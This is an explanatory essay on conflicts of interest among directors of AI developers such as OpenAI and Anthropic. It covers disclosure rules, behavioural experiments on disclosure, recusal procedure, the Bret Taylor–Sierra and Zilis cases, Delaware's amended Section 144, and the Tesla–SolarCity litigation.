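On Schedule L, another part of the return, a charity must report actual transactions with directors, their relatives or entities they control if the payments exceed certain limits, generally $100,000 in a year. The charity gives the name, the relationship, the amount and a short description.

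For customer directors at OpenAI, though, Schedule L has a large gap. An outside company counts only if insiders and their relatives hold more than 35 percent of it, and most chief executives of large listed companies own far less than that. For a corporation, the stake is measured by voting power, so David Vélez, a founder of Nubank, is more likely to meet the threshold than Robin Vince, who runs BNY but did not found it.

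The other, more serious gap is that the return covers only the charity, while customers normally sign contracts with the for-profit company it controls. Quora could pay that company $50 million a year without the payment appearing on Schedule L, even if D'Angelo owned all of Quora. California's form has no 35 percent test, but it too covers only the charity's own transactions.

A charity can also file its return long after a deal is signed. If its financial year ends in December, an extension can give it until 15 November of the following year. A deal signed in January 2023 might therefore stay off the public record until November 2024, a year after the board fired Altman.

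A stock market listing would require OpenAI to disclose much more. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also filed a confidential draft prospectus. The public version would have to cover reportable deals with directors' companies in the last full financial year and the two before it. If OpenAI waited for its 2026 accounts, that period would start in 2024, so investors would learn of any reportable payments from Quora, BNY and Nubank since then, but not what Quora paid in 2023.

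### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 had to meet these standards. A reportable contract with Novartis would appear in its section on related-party transactions, with an amount. If the board considered a smaller contract when it judged Narasimhan's independence, the section on directors should disclose the type of relationship. A contract missing from the first section can still appear in the second, so checking whether a director's company is a customer requires reading both.

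Narasimhan could have a conflict even if Novartis bought nothing from Anthropic. The filing includes case-study images for Anthropic customers, and Rijo lists the drug maker Lilly among them. Lilly competes with Novartis, so a board paper about Lilly's use of Claude might interest Narasimhan as Novartis's chief executive. With no payment between Novartis and Anthropic, the SEC's rule on related-party transactions would not cover this case, but a good register of interests would.

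The listing also made public several documents about who controls the company. On 7 October loops complained that outsiders could not read the agreement governing the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Less than three weeks later Anthropic filed it as one of 33 exhibits, which also included its agreement with the founders and the terms of directors' pay. Other exhibits show that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities. Before the filing, an outsider assessing his power on the board could not have added those votes to his own.

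According to loops, the charter in force before the listing gave the chief executive the deciding vote when the board tied, unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. That rule works only if the other directors know about his interests and someone has the authority to decide that one of those interests is a conflict.

Anthropic disclosed much more about its dealings with suppliers than any appointment notice discloses about a director's company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven companies bought shares in a private sale alongside the public one, and that five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Google paid about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion in financing that Anthropic could still request from it. AMD paid $2.5 billion towards its earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic installs AMD's chips.

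Zinner is careful to add that having rights under such contracts doesn't show that a supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

Amazon and Google may not count as related parties under the SEC's rule, which covers shareholders with more than 5 percent of a class of voting securities. Both own well over 5 percent of Anthropic's stock, but as nonvoting Class N shares. Broadcom, which has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent, bought only about $1 billion of stock. That is about 12 million shares at the offer price, compared with the 980 million the public bought before the underwriters' extra shares. The public can read much of these financing agreements because a company must file its material contracts, whoever the other party is.

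Besides Google's revenue targets, Anthropic blacked out the price of its chips. SEC rules allow a company to withhold immaterial terms that it treats as private. Secrecy about chip prices is easy to understand, but it is harder to see why investors would consider the revenue targets immaterial when billions of dollars may depend on them. Anthropic could argue that the size of the funding is material and the exact targets are not.

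The later amendments added financial information. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes third-quarter results and new text on AI safety in the 2 November version. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust, the founders' share and the controlled company exemption in almost the same terms as in October. Anthropic again called the trustees, who choose most of the directors, "financially disinterested", but that doesn't make the directors they choose disinterested.

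### Experiments on disclosure

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that people who know about a conflict will allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested that assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely gave each person a suggestion.

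The estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate. So did some of their advisers, but other advisers earned more when the estimates were high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers disclosed this conflict to some estimators and hid it from the rest.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | About $16.50 | About $14 |
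| High estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by about $4 more. People who were told about the conflict marked the advice down by about $6 instead of about $3, which was not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. They ended up with higher estimates than people who were not told about it, and they earned less.

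Cain and colleagues looked for the reasons in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a set of four studies. One reason was that advisers who expected people to discount their advice exaggerated to make up for it. Advisers also felt morally freer to look after themselves once the other person had received a warning. The last study found a partial remedy, as people discounted biased advice more when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice.

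Later experiments produced mixed results. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found no overall effect on how honest advisers were or how much people trusted them. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers worked under a strong norm of putting the client first. Disclosure can therefore cause the harm seen in the coin experiment, but it doesn't always. A duty of loyalty is a norm of the kind Sah studied, so disclosure may reduce bias on a board that takes that duty seriously.

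Disclosure looks more useful when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments with real money in which advisers could accept or refuse an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the person they advised. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to refuse it. Letting advisers choose whether to disclose had a similar effect, because those without a conflict could then say so.

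A customer director can't avoid the whole conflict without leaving one of the two jobs, but can avoid parts of it, such as a special discount, early access to a model or a personal investment in a rival developer. Disclosure could lead the director to give up some of these. The chief executive in the model entry, for example, might decide that the four weeks of early access wasn't worth having if the public would read about it.

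### What a board can do with the information

The people in the coin experiment could use a disclosure only to guess how far to lower the adviser's number. They could not ask for another adviser, examine the jar themselves or punish someone who misled them. Members of the public reading about a director's job are in much the same position. Shareholders have more options, though at Anthropic the founders' share can outvote all the others on general matters.

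If a customer director recommends lower prices for businesses, the other directors can ask the finance department what the cut would cost, get a second recommendation from someone with no stake, and decide without the customer director in the room. This resembles the remedy in the 2011 studies, since the directors can compare biased advice with unbiased advice.

They can also penalize the director, for example by removing them from a committee or asking them to resign. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) added penalties to the laboratory setting by letting people pay to punish their advisers. Disclosure combined with that threat did restrain biased advice. A director who expects to work with the same colleagues for years has more to lose than an anonymous student in an experiment.

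The board's advantage shrinks when the director knows something that nobody else in the company does. The board can check a contract price against its own records, but it can't do the same with a director's claim about what other customers will do. Suppose a bank's chief executive tells the board that banks will leave unless the developer relaxes its usage rules. The other directors may know that the speaker would benefit and still not know how much of the warning to believe, which puts them in nearly the same position as the people looking at the jar. They should ask several other banks before they decide.

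Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because turning it down would have looked like an accusation of bias. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private.

Directors know each other much better than the participants did, and it is awkward to tell a colleague of five years that you don't trust their judgment on a contract. So the secretary, rather than the conflicted director, should present the register entry, and the other directors should discuss it after that director has left the room. The chair can ask for their views in writing beforehand, so that nobody has to be the first to object.

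## Carrying out a recusal

A director who leaves the room for a vote may already have read the papers, discussed the proposal with the executives who wrote it and shared an opinion of it with colleagues. A recusal therefore has to start weeks before the meeting, and someone has to decide when it ends.

The IRS's *Sample Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) covers most of the steps in a few pages. The IRS encourages charities to adopt it but notes that it "does not prescribe any specific requirements", so an AI developer is free to adapt it. The developer would need to, because the policy deals with single transactions, while many of a developer's conflicts arise over prices, products and research.

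### Raising the conflict and ruling on it

Suppose an AI developer's board will decide on 20 May whether to renew a large contract with a bank, and the bank's chief executive is one of the board's nine directors. On 29 April the secretary sends the directors a list of agenda items, without papers, and compares it with the register of interests. Under the IRS policy, directors are responsible for disclosing their own conflicts. But a director may not recognise a conflict in an item called "Project Heron", so the secretary should also raise any conflict that the register shows.

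The policy applies to directors with a financial interest, which means they own part of, or are paid by, an organisation that deals or is negotiating with the charity. A developer should extend this definition to include competitors it has no dealings with and directors' unpaid duties to others.

A financial interest is not always a conflict of interest. Brauer and Kaiser explain in *Tax-Exempt Health Care Organizations Revised Conflicts of Interest Policy* that the IRS added a sentence to its 1999 version of the policy to make this clear. A director with $500 of the bank's shares has a financial interest in the renewal, but few boards would send them out of the room. After the director with the interest has answered questions and left, the other directors vote on whether it is a conflict.

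The company secretary needs to know whether a director is recused before sending out the papers for a meeting, so companies often let the chair or top lawyer make a provisional ruling, which the other directors confirm at the meeting. But the lawyer usually reports to the chief executive, and a chief executive who is in trouble could use a broad recusal to remove a hostile vote. At OpenAI in 2023, a ruling that kept D'Angelo out of the decision on Altman would have left the other three directors who voted to fire him one vote short. It is safer to have a director with no tie to the matter make the provisional ruling, and to let the director concerned appeal to the rest of the board.

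### Withholding the papers

The IRS procedure covers who attends the meeting but not who has read the board papers. This is a serious omission for an AI developer, because a director who knows the lowest price the company would accept can use that knowledge without voting.

Directors of Delaware companies generally have a right to see the company's information, so a secretary shouldn't withhold papers from a director without telling them. The simplest solution is for directors to agree in writing, when they join, that the board may withhold papers on the subjects listed in their register entry. The secretary then tells them each time a paper is withheld and roughly what it is about.

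Maintaining an information barrier is mostly clerical work. The software that boards use for their papers lets the secretary choose who can open each document and records who opened it. But the same facts turn up in several documents. The bank's renewal may appear in the sales forecast, the budget, the chief executive's monthly letter and the minutes of the last meeting. If the secretary withholds only the paper titled "Contract renewal", the director can still read the proposed price in the forecast. Someone has to search the whole pack and prepare a second version for the director with those lines removed.

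The barrier also has to cover the director's email. Robin Vince told Axios that BNY's AI platform, Eliza, uses his calendar and email to plan his day. If OpenAI's board papers went to his BNY account, they could end up in the bank's systems, where his staff might see them. OpenAI could avoid this by giving outside directors a separate account and asking them not to forward anything from it.

### The meeting, the vote and the minutes

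On 20 May the bank's chief executive may speak before leaving. The IRS policy allows a director with a conflict to make a presentation but requires them to leave before the others discuss the deal and vote. The presentation gives the board some of the customer's knowledge, but it also lets one side of a negotiation address the other side's decision-makers, which no other customer can do. The board can limit this advantage by sending its questions in advance and leaving any bargaining to the two companies' staff.

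Some company boards let a conflicted director stay for the discussion and abstain from the vote. The board can then use the director's knowledge throughout the discussion, but colleagues are less likely to say that a bank is getting too good a deal while its chief executive is listening.

The policy next requires the board to look for a better deal. The chair can appoint someone without a conflict to investigate alternatives, and the board then decides whether it could reasonably get better terms from a deal that wouldn't create a conflict. This step suits a charity that is buying something. A developer selling to a director's bank has to ask instead what other banks of that size pay, and whether another customer would pay more for the same computing capacity.

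If no better deal is available, a majority of the disinterested directors must decide whether the proposed one is fair and in the organisation's interest. If one of nine directors is recused, that requires five of the remaining eight votes. Delaware has its own rules on the legal effect of such a vote.

The 1999 version, written for hospitals, has a rule on pay that AI developers could usefully copy. Directors may not vote on their own pay, and a doctor whom the hospital pays must also stay out of discussions and votes on other doctors' pay, though doctors on the board can still provide information. People in the same position share an interest even when the decision isn't about any one of them. If an AI developer applied the rule to customers, a director who is a bank's chief executive would stay out of decisions on prices for all banks.

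The minutes must record the disclosure, the board's ruling on it, who was present for the discussion and vote, what alternatives the board considered and how the vote went. A developer should also record when the director left and returned, and which papers were withheld from them. An entry might read: "The chief executive of the bank answered three written questions, left at 2.10 pm and returned at 2.55 pm. The secretary had withheld paper 7 and page 12 of the budget. Eight directors compared the terms with those of two similar customers and approved the renewal by seven votes to one." The bank's chief executive should get a copy of the minutes with the terms removed.

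Under the IRS policy, if the board has good reason to suspect that a director has failed to disclose a conflict, it tells the director why and hears their explanation. It then investigates further if necessary and disciplines the director if the suspicion proves right. Every director also signs a statement each year that they have read the policy and agree to follow it.

OpenAI described a lighter routine for monitoring and enforcing its conflict policy in its nonprofit's tax return for 2021. It said that the secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy every year and answered their questions. A reminder helps only directors who already suspect they have a conflict. OpenAI has since said that it strengthened the policy, and the new version may include proper checks.

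### Ending a recusal

The IRS procedure has no step for ending a recusal, probably because a single transaction ends by itself. But the bank's contract might run for three years, with disputes about service and then another renewal. When the recusal begins, the board should record what will end it. For example, the director could return to discussions of the bank's sector once the contract is signed, but stay out of disputes under the contract for as long as they work for the bank or hold a significant number of its shares.

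When a director is recused over a competing product, launch day is a natural point to end the recusal from the launch plan, but not from plans for the next version. Old papers should usually stay closed to the director after a recusal ends, because the information in them can remain valuable. For example, a discount agreed in May is still useful to the bank when it negotiates again three years later.

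### Bret Taylor and Sierra

Bret Taylor was well into setting up his AI company, Sierra, when he became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023. Sierra, which sells companies AI agents that deal with their customers, launched the following February with 30 employees, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Chairman Bret Taylor Launches AI Chatbot Startup Sierra*.

Just before the launch, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself* (Robison, 2024) reported that Taylor had promised to step out of decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap". Taylor didn't think Sierra and OpenAI competed. He said Sierra was a customer of OpenAI and several other developers, and worked at "a slightly higher altitude" because it made a product for businesses and was not trying to build artificial general intelligence. He added that his job at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations.

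The altitude argument was reasonable in early 2024, when OpenAI was mainly selling models and ChatGPT and Sierra was building on models like those. But it described only the companies' positions at the time, and nothing prevented OpenAI from moving into Sierra's business. The governance argument was weaker from the start, because an AI developer's board approves its strategy, acquisitions and largest contracts, the decisions that could hurt or help Sierra most.

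Taylor had planned to step away after the transition, so he may not have expected the question to last, but he has now been chair for three years.

During that time the two companies' business relationship has grown closer. By November 2025 Sierra's customers could publish their agents directly in ChatGPT, according to TBPN Digest (2025), so OpenAI was both a supplier to Sierra and a way for its agents to reach the public. Taylor was by then distinguishing agents built for one company's tasks, such as refinancing a mortgage, from general-purpose agents for consumers, a distinction that separated Sierra's products from ChatGPT.

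In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, which Fortune (2026) described as a platform on which companies can build, deploy and manage AI agents. A company that wants an agent to answer its customers can now build one with OpenAI's tools or buy one from Sierra. The two companies also cooperate. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* lists Sierra among a small group of companies that will deploy Frontier.

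Syllable AI, a smaller company in Sierra's line of business, built its own platform on OpenAI's technology. Its *OpenAI Launched Frontier* (2026) called OpenAI "now a competitor" and said the company felt "a little bit burned". As a vendor, Syllable is not neutral, and Sierra's closer partnership with OpenAI may protect it. But both companies sell customer service agents, so if Frontier competes with Syllable, it probably competes with Sierra to some extent.

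Taylor also has far more at stake than he did in 2024. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) announced in November that the company was raising money at a valuation of $30 billion and had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue. At that valuation, each 1 percent of the company is worth $300 million. Sierra charges for results, such as a resolved complaint, rather than usage, so it could keep the saving if OpenAI cut its model prices. Taylor therefore has a customer's interest in OpenAI's pricing as well as a competitor's interest in Frontier. One of Sierra's main investors is GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, which competes with OpenAI.

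There is no public record of Taylor leaving any particular discussion or vote at OpenAI. He may have recused himself many times, including from everything to do with Frontier, but neither he nor OpenAI has published a list. In its tax return for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI's nonprofit counted eight of its nine directors as independent. Altman is presumably the exception, which would make Taylor one of the eight.

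Recusal is also harder for a chair than for other directors. A chair helps set the agenda and talks to the chief executive between meetings, so they can influence whether a subject reaches the board. Someone else has to rule on the chair's conflicts and run the meeting when the chair leaves. OpenAI hasn't said publicly who does either.

Robin Vince could be one of the directors deciding on Taylor's conflicts. Taylor's company, Sierra, names Vince's bank, BNY, as a customer, so BNY pays Sierra for a service it depends on. If the board were considering a contract between OpenAI and Sierra, the IRS definition wouldn't cover this relationship, because BNY would not be a party to the contract. Under a better rule, the board would also check whether the directors making the ruling have business ties to the colleague they are ruling on.

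Taylor's promise was acceptable when his start-up had 30 employees and OpenAI had no rival product, but it is now too vague. When Paul Christiano joined its board, the OpenAI Foundation named the subjects he would avoid in his government job. It could do the same for its chair by listing Frontier, business pricing and any purchase of an agent company. If Frontier's sales are large enough, the ban on interlocking directorates could apply, and recusal would no longer be enough.

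### A year's agenda

A board can tell whether recusal is workable by counting the items a director would miss in a year. In the hypothetical example below, an AI developer's board meets for 40 hours a year. One director runs a bank that uses the developer's models and plans to launch an assistant built on its next model. Another runs a company that sells customer service agents built on several developers' models.

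| Agenda item | Hours | Bank's chief executive | Agent company's chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for businesses | 3 | Leaves | Leaves |
| Plans for business agents | 5 | Stays | Leaves |
| Plans for consumer products | 3 | Stays | Stays |
| Contract to supply agents to a rival bank | 2 | Leaves | Leaves |
| Purchase of a start-up that makes agents | 4 | Stays | Leaves |
| Release of a new model | 4 | Leaves | Leaves |
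| Executive pay | 3 | Stays | Stays, but doesn't see sales targets for agents |
| Computing contracts | 5 | Stays | Stays |
| Accounts and budget | 6 | Stays | Stays, but doesn't see figures for agents |
| Security and legal risk | 5 | Stays | Stays |
| **Hours missed** | **40 in total** | **9** | **18** |

The agent company's chief executive misses 45 percent of the board's time and sees an edited version of the budget. That share is far above a 25 percent limit, and this director should resign. The bank's chief executive misses 22.5 percent, just under the limit, and can stay.

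Small changes in the bank's business would greatly change how many hours its chief executive misses. If the bank dropped its plan to launch an assistant on the new model, the chief executive could stay for the release discussion and would miss only five hours. If the bank started selling its own agents to other banks, the chief executive would also have to leave the discussions of agent plans and the start-up, and would miss as much as the competitor.

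The total also does not show which hours the director misses. The board probably wanted a bank's chief executive for their views on pricing, agents for businesses, contracts with banks and whether a new model is reliable enough to release. Those four items take 14 hours, and the director has to leave for nine of those hours. The director can still help with the plans for agents, and a banker knows a good deal about security. But for executive pay, computing contracts and the accounts, a retired finance director would do just as well and would have no conflict.

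Letting the director speak before leaving preserves some of the knowledge the board would lose through the recusal. For example, before the release discussion, the bank's chief executive could tell the board which mistakes the bank's staff had found while testing the model. But any customer with early access could give the same presentation without being a director, so the more a board relies on such presentations, the weaker its reason for giving a customer a seat.

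Of the two positions, the agent company's is closer to Taylor's. He might miss much less than 18 hours in 40 if Frontier takes up little of the board's time, but OpenAI doesn't publish its board's agendas. OpenAI's secretary could do this kind of count in an afternoon.

### How recusals go wrong

A director who leaves the room when required can still influence a decision or pass on what they know through private conversations. Shivon Zilis's time on OpenAI's board shows how hard this is for a board to see. Elon Musk had left the board in 2018. Zilis was an executive at his companies while she was a director, and she kept secret that she had twins with him in 2021.

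At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer said the relationship had put Zilis in a position to give Musk information, "which she did" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Asked whether passing information to Musk had been part of her job while she was on the board, Zilis answered "Certainly not" (California Insider, 2026). She left the board after Musk launched a competitor, xAI. The court dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about OpenAI's conduct, so it didn't settle whether Zilis had broken any duty.

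The trial revealed messages that the other directors would not normally have seen. A board can look for smaller signs of informal influence, such as a proposal that changes between drafts without a recorded reason, or calls between a recused director and the executives working on the deal. It can ask those executives to report any contact with the director about the deal to the secretary.

Colleagues can also be too trusting. A witness at the trial said he had learned about Zilis's children from the media but trusted her to manage any conflict. Such trust is normal among people who work together, and it tends to make a board scrutinize deals with a director's company less closely, even after the director has left the room. The board may spend 40 minutes on an ordinary customer's renewal and five on a colleague's, or approve every deal with directors' companies while regularly sending others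 back for better terms. Minutes that record times and votes will show both patterns.

The dates in a board's records can show that a recusal came too late. Suppose a director recuses themselves in June from the purchase of a start-up, but the minutes show that they attended the first discussion of it in March, or the software log shows that they opened the valuation in May. By June they already know the price the board has in mind. The secretary can't undo that, but the board can still find out what the director has seen, warn them not to use it, and consider whether the director's own company should stay out of the bidding.

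When a recusal is too narrow, the director leaves while the board discusses their own company's contract, then votes on something that matters just as much to that company. A general price cut, for example, could save a large customer millions without its contract appearing on the agenda. To catch this, the secretary can compare the subjects in each director's register entry with the recusals in the past year's minutes. If the entry lists business pricing, computing capacity and coding tools, but the only recorded recusal is from the company's contract, either the board didn't discuss those three subjects that year or the director stayed for them.

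## Approving a deal in which a director has a stake

When a company buys from, sells to or invests in a business that one of its directors partly owns, shareholders can sue over the terms. The director's recusal doesn't show that the other directors got a fair deal. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC are both Delaware corporations, so Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law sets out the steps that protect their directors from such a lawsuit.

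Delaware strengthened that protection in March 2025. The deleted wording in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) shows that the old section only kept a director's interest from making a contract void by itself. Directors who followed its steps could still face a claim that they had breached their duty of loyalty. Now, if the board follows the steps, a court can't award damages or order other remedies against a director or officer because of the conflict.

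### Three ways to protect a deal

A board needs only one of the three protections in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*:

- a majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, after everyone on the board or committee has learned the material facts;
- a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders favour the deal, and those shareholders are informed and free from coercion;
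- the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

The material facts include any part the director played in starting or negotiating the deal, which the old text did not mention. A chief executive who owned shares in a supplier and phoned it to suggest a contract would have to tell the board about both the shares and the call.

Approval by the directors requires a majority of the disinterested directors "then serving", so a director who is absent or abstains still counts in the total and in effect votes against the deal. Approval by shareholders requires only a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders, so those who don't vote aren't counted. Open Casebook notes that earlier case law required approval from a majority of all disinterested shares. If disinterested shareholders hold 100 million shares and vote 60 million of them, a deal now needs just over 30 million votes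 instead of just over 50 million.

A board that gets neither vote has to rely on the deal being fair, which a court judges afterwards. Slights (2022) explains the test in *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, his ruling on Tesla's purchase of SolarCity. The court looks at whether the price was fair and whether there was fair dealing, meaning who started the deal, when, and how the company negotiated and approved it. The defendants usually have to prove both. This review is far stricter than the business judgment rule, and it can take years.

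### Who counts as disinterested

A disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who has one. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Section 144 sets no dollar amount, so a board has to consider what the deal is worth to that director.

If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, the law presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party. Before the amendment, courts decided this under case law, according to Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026). A shareholder now needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. The director's nomination by someone with a stake in the deal isn't enough.

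The presumption applies the exchange tests, with their weaknesses, to a different question. A bank's chief executive who sits on an AI developer's board might pass Nasdaq's test because the bank's payments are small relative to the developer's revenue. Read literally, the presumption could apply even to the developer's contract with that bank, because the chief executive is not personally a party to it. A shareholder could easily rebut the presumption by pointing to the director's job. Rebutting it would be much harder if a director held a stake in a supplier through a private fund, or hoped the supplier would invest in their next company, because an outsider may never find the facts.

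Anthropic's directors can use this presumption now that the company has listed its shares, but OpenAI's directors can't until their company lists its own. For now, describing D'Angelo or anyone else as independent gives OpenAI no advantage in court under Section 144.

### Controlling shareholders

Section 144 is stricter when the person with the stake controls the company. A controlling shareholder is someone who has most of the votes, can choose most of the directors, or holds at least a third of the votes and has enough authority over management to have power equivalent to a majority holder's.

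In most deals with a controlling shareholder, the board can still choose between approval by directors and approval by shareholders. If it chooses directors, the approval must come from a committee with power to negotiate and reject the deal. If it chooses shareholders, the deal must be conditional on their vote from the time it is submitted to them. When a controlling shareholder takes a company private by buying out everyone else, the deal needs both approvals. In all these deals, fairness can take the place of the required approvals.

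Anthropic's founders probably qualify as controlling shareholders because their Class F share carries just over half of the general vote. Anthropic would be unwise to rely on an ordinary board vote if it bought a start-up from one of them. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, so a deal between the two would probably also fall under the stricter rules for controlling shareholders. Microsoft's holding of about 27 percent is below the one-third threshold, and Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic.

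### The constitutional challenge

Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the amendment soon after it became law. He had sued over a $117 million asset purchase involving Clearway's controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced the powers of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company cases, and had wiped out shareholders' existing claims.

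The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*. The amendment therefore also covers deals from before 2025. It does not apply to lawsuits already pending on 17 February 2025, the day legislators introduced the bill, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025).

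### The votes on a nine-member board

Suppose an AI developer with nine directors wants to buy computing capacity from a supplier, and four of the directors own shares in the supplier. The other five are disinterested, so Section 144 requires three of their votes. The board must also meet Delaware's ordinary rules, under which five directors make a quorum and a decision needs a majority of those present.

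If the four leave and the company counts them as absent, the remaining five are a quorum and three votes are enough. If the four stay and abstain, nine directors are present and approval needs five votes, so all five disinterested directors have to agree. If the four stay and vote for the deal, it would pass six to three with the support of only two disinterested directors, but it would not have Section 144's protection.

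If the interested directors leave the room and a disinterested director is ill, only four directors remain, one short of a quorum. Delaware law lets interested directors count towards the quorum, so one of them can stay, silently, to make five. It would be simpler for the sick director to join by telephone, which Delaware treats as being present.

If a fifth director then inherits shares in the supplier, most of the board has a stake. The deal then needs a committee of at least two directors, each of whom the board has found to be disinterested.

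| Directors with a stake | How the decision is made | Disinterested votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four | They leave; five directors vote | Three of five |
| Four | They stay and abstain | Five of five |
| Four | They stay and vote for the deal | Three of five |
| Five | A committee of all four disinterested directors | Three of four |
| Five | A committee of three | Two of three |
| Five | A committee of two | Both |

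Two of the nine directors can therefore protect a deal that the other seven don't vote on. The full board also creates the committee, and most directors have a stake in the deal. The four disinterested directors need at least one of the others for a quorum, and that director could push to put the two most agreeable of the four on the committee. Appointing all four avoids that choice and raises the number of votes needed to three.

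With four interested directors, the board may also use a committee, and because the statute sets no minimum size in that case, a committee of one could in theory approve the contract. On a board of three, the size of OpenAI's in late 2023, two interested directors would leave only one disinterested director, which would rule out approval by disinterested directors.

### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity

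SolarCity, which installed solar panels and lent customers the money to pay for them, was running short of cash in early 2016. Elon Musk's cousins Peter and Lyndon Rive had founded it. Musk was chairman of both SolarCity and Tesla and owned about 22 percent of each. His rocket company, SpaceX, had bought $255 million of SolarCity's bonds.

Musk owned about 22% of both Tesla and SolarCity, so he had little to gain from Tesla overpaying. If Tesla overpaid by $100 million, he would gain about $22 million as a SolarCity shareholder and lose about the same as a Tesla shareholder. He gained much more from Tesla buying SolarCity at all, because SolarCity's collapse would have reduced the value of his shares and hurt his cousins and SpaceX. The shareholders who later sued called the purchase a bailout.

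Besides Musk, Tesla's seven directors included his brother Kimbal; Antonio Gracias, who also sat on SolarCity's board; and Brad Buss, SolarCity's chief financial officer until that February. Two more, Ira Ehrenpreis and Steve Jurvetson, had venture capital firms that had invested in SolarCity. Robyn Denholm was the only director whose independence the shareholders did not seriously dispute.

The board turned Musk down in February and March, but on 31 May it agreed to look at a purchase. Musk and Gracias would recuse themselves from any vote, including votes on the price, but could attend some meetings and strategic discussions because they knew the solar industry. *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Valihura, 2023), the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on the appeal, describes how involved Musk could remain under this arrangement.

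Musk had asked Tesla's finance chief to analyse a merger before proposing it to the board. He had told Lyndon Rive that Tesla would buy SolarCity, and promised that any offer would come with a short-term loan. He also helped choose Tesla's law firm.

At the board meeting on 20 June, Musk seems to have suggested paying $28.50 a share for SolarCity, while Tesla's bank, Evercore, recommended $25 to $27. He and Gracias then left, and the other directors approved an opening offer of 0.122 to 0.131 Tesla shares for each SolarCity share, worth about $26.50 to $28.50.

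In July Elon Musk arranged daily calls with Evercore. When the bankers decided that Tesla should lower its offer, they told him on 21 July, a day before they told the board. While the board was still negotiating, he published a new plan for Tesla that made the case for buying SolarCity. Before the shareholders voted, he also demonstrated a solar roof that didn't work yet. Kimbal Musk, who had borrowed against his SolarCity shares, never recused himself from the board's discussions or its vote.

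After an eleven-day trial, Slights criticised all of this and called the case a "parable of unnecessary peril". He wrote that the board should have formed a committee of indisputably independent directors, "even if that meant it was a committee of one", and that Musk should have stayed away unless the committee asked for his input. Nobody at the trial explained why the board hadn't formed one.

He still ruled for Musk, mainly because he found that the price was fair and that SolarCity was worth at least what Tesla paid. He also found that the other directors had resisted Musk. Denholm led the negotiations for almost six weeks. The board refused to provide the loan Musk had promised and secured the right to withdraw if SolarCity breached the terms of its debts. After learning how little cash SolarCity had, Tesla cut its offer to 0.110 shares, 10 to 16 percent below the opening range. About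 85 percent of the votes cast by Tesla's shareholders supported the purchase, which was worth about $2.1 billion when it closed in November 2016.

The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2023. It found that the trial judge had put some weight on a SolarCity share price that didn't reflect private information about the company's finances, but that the other evidence was enough to show that the price was fair. The shareholders had based their case on SolarCity being insolvent, which they could not prove.

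Musk won because the price was fair, but only after years in court. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein report in *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee* that the shareholders sought more than $13 billion. The other six directors settled before trial for $60 million, which their insurance covered. A special committee would have cost much less.

### SolarCity under the new law

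Musk would have had an easier case today. He held 22 percent of Tesla's votes, which is below the one-third threshold, so he would not count as a controlling shareholder however much influence he had over the company. The shareholders' vote alone might have protected the deal if a court agreed that Tesla had told them enough.

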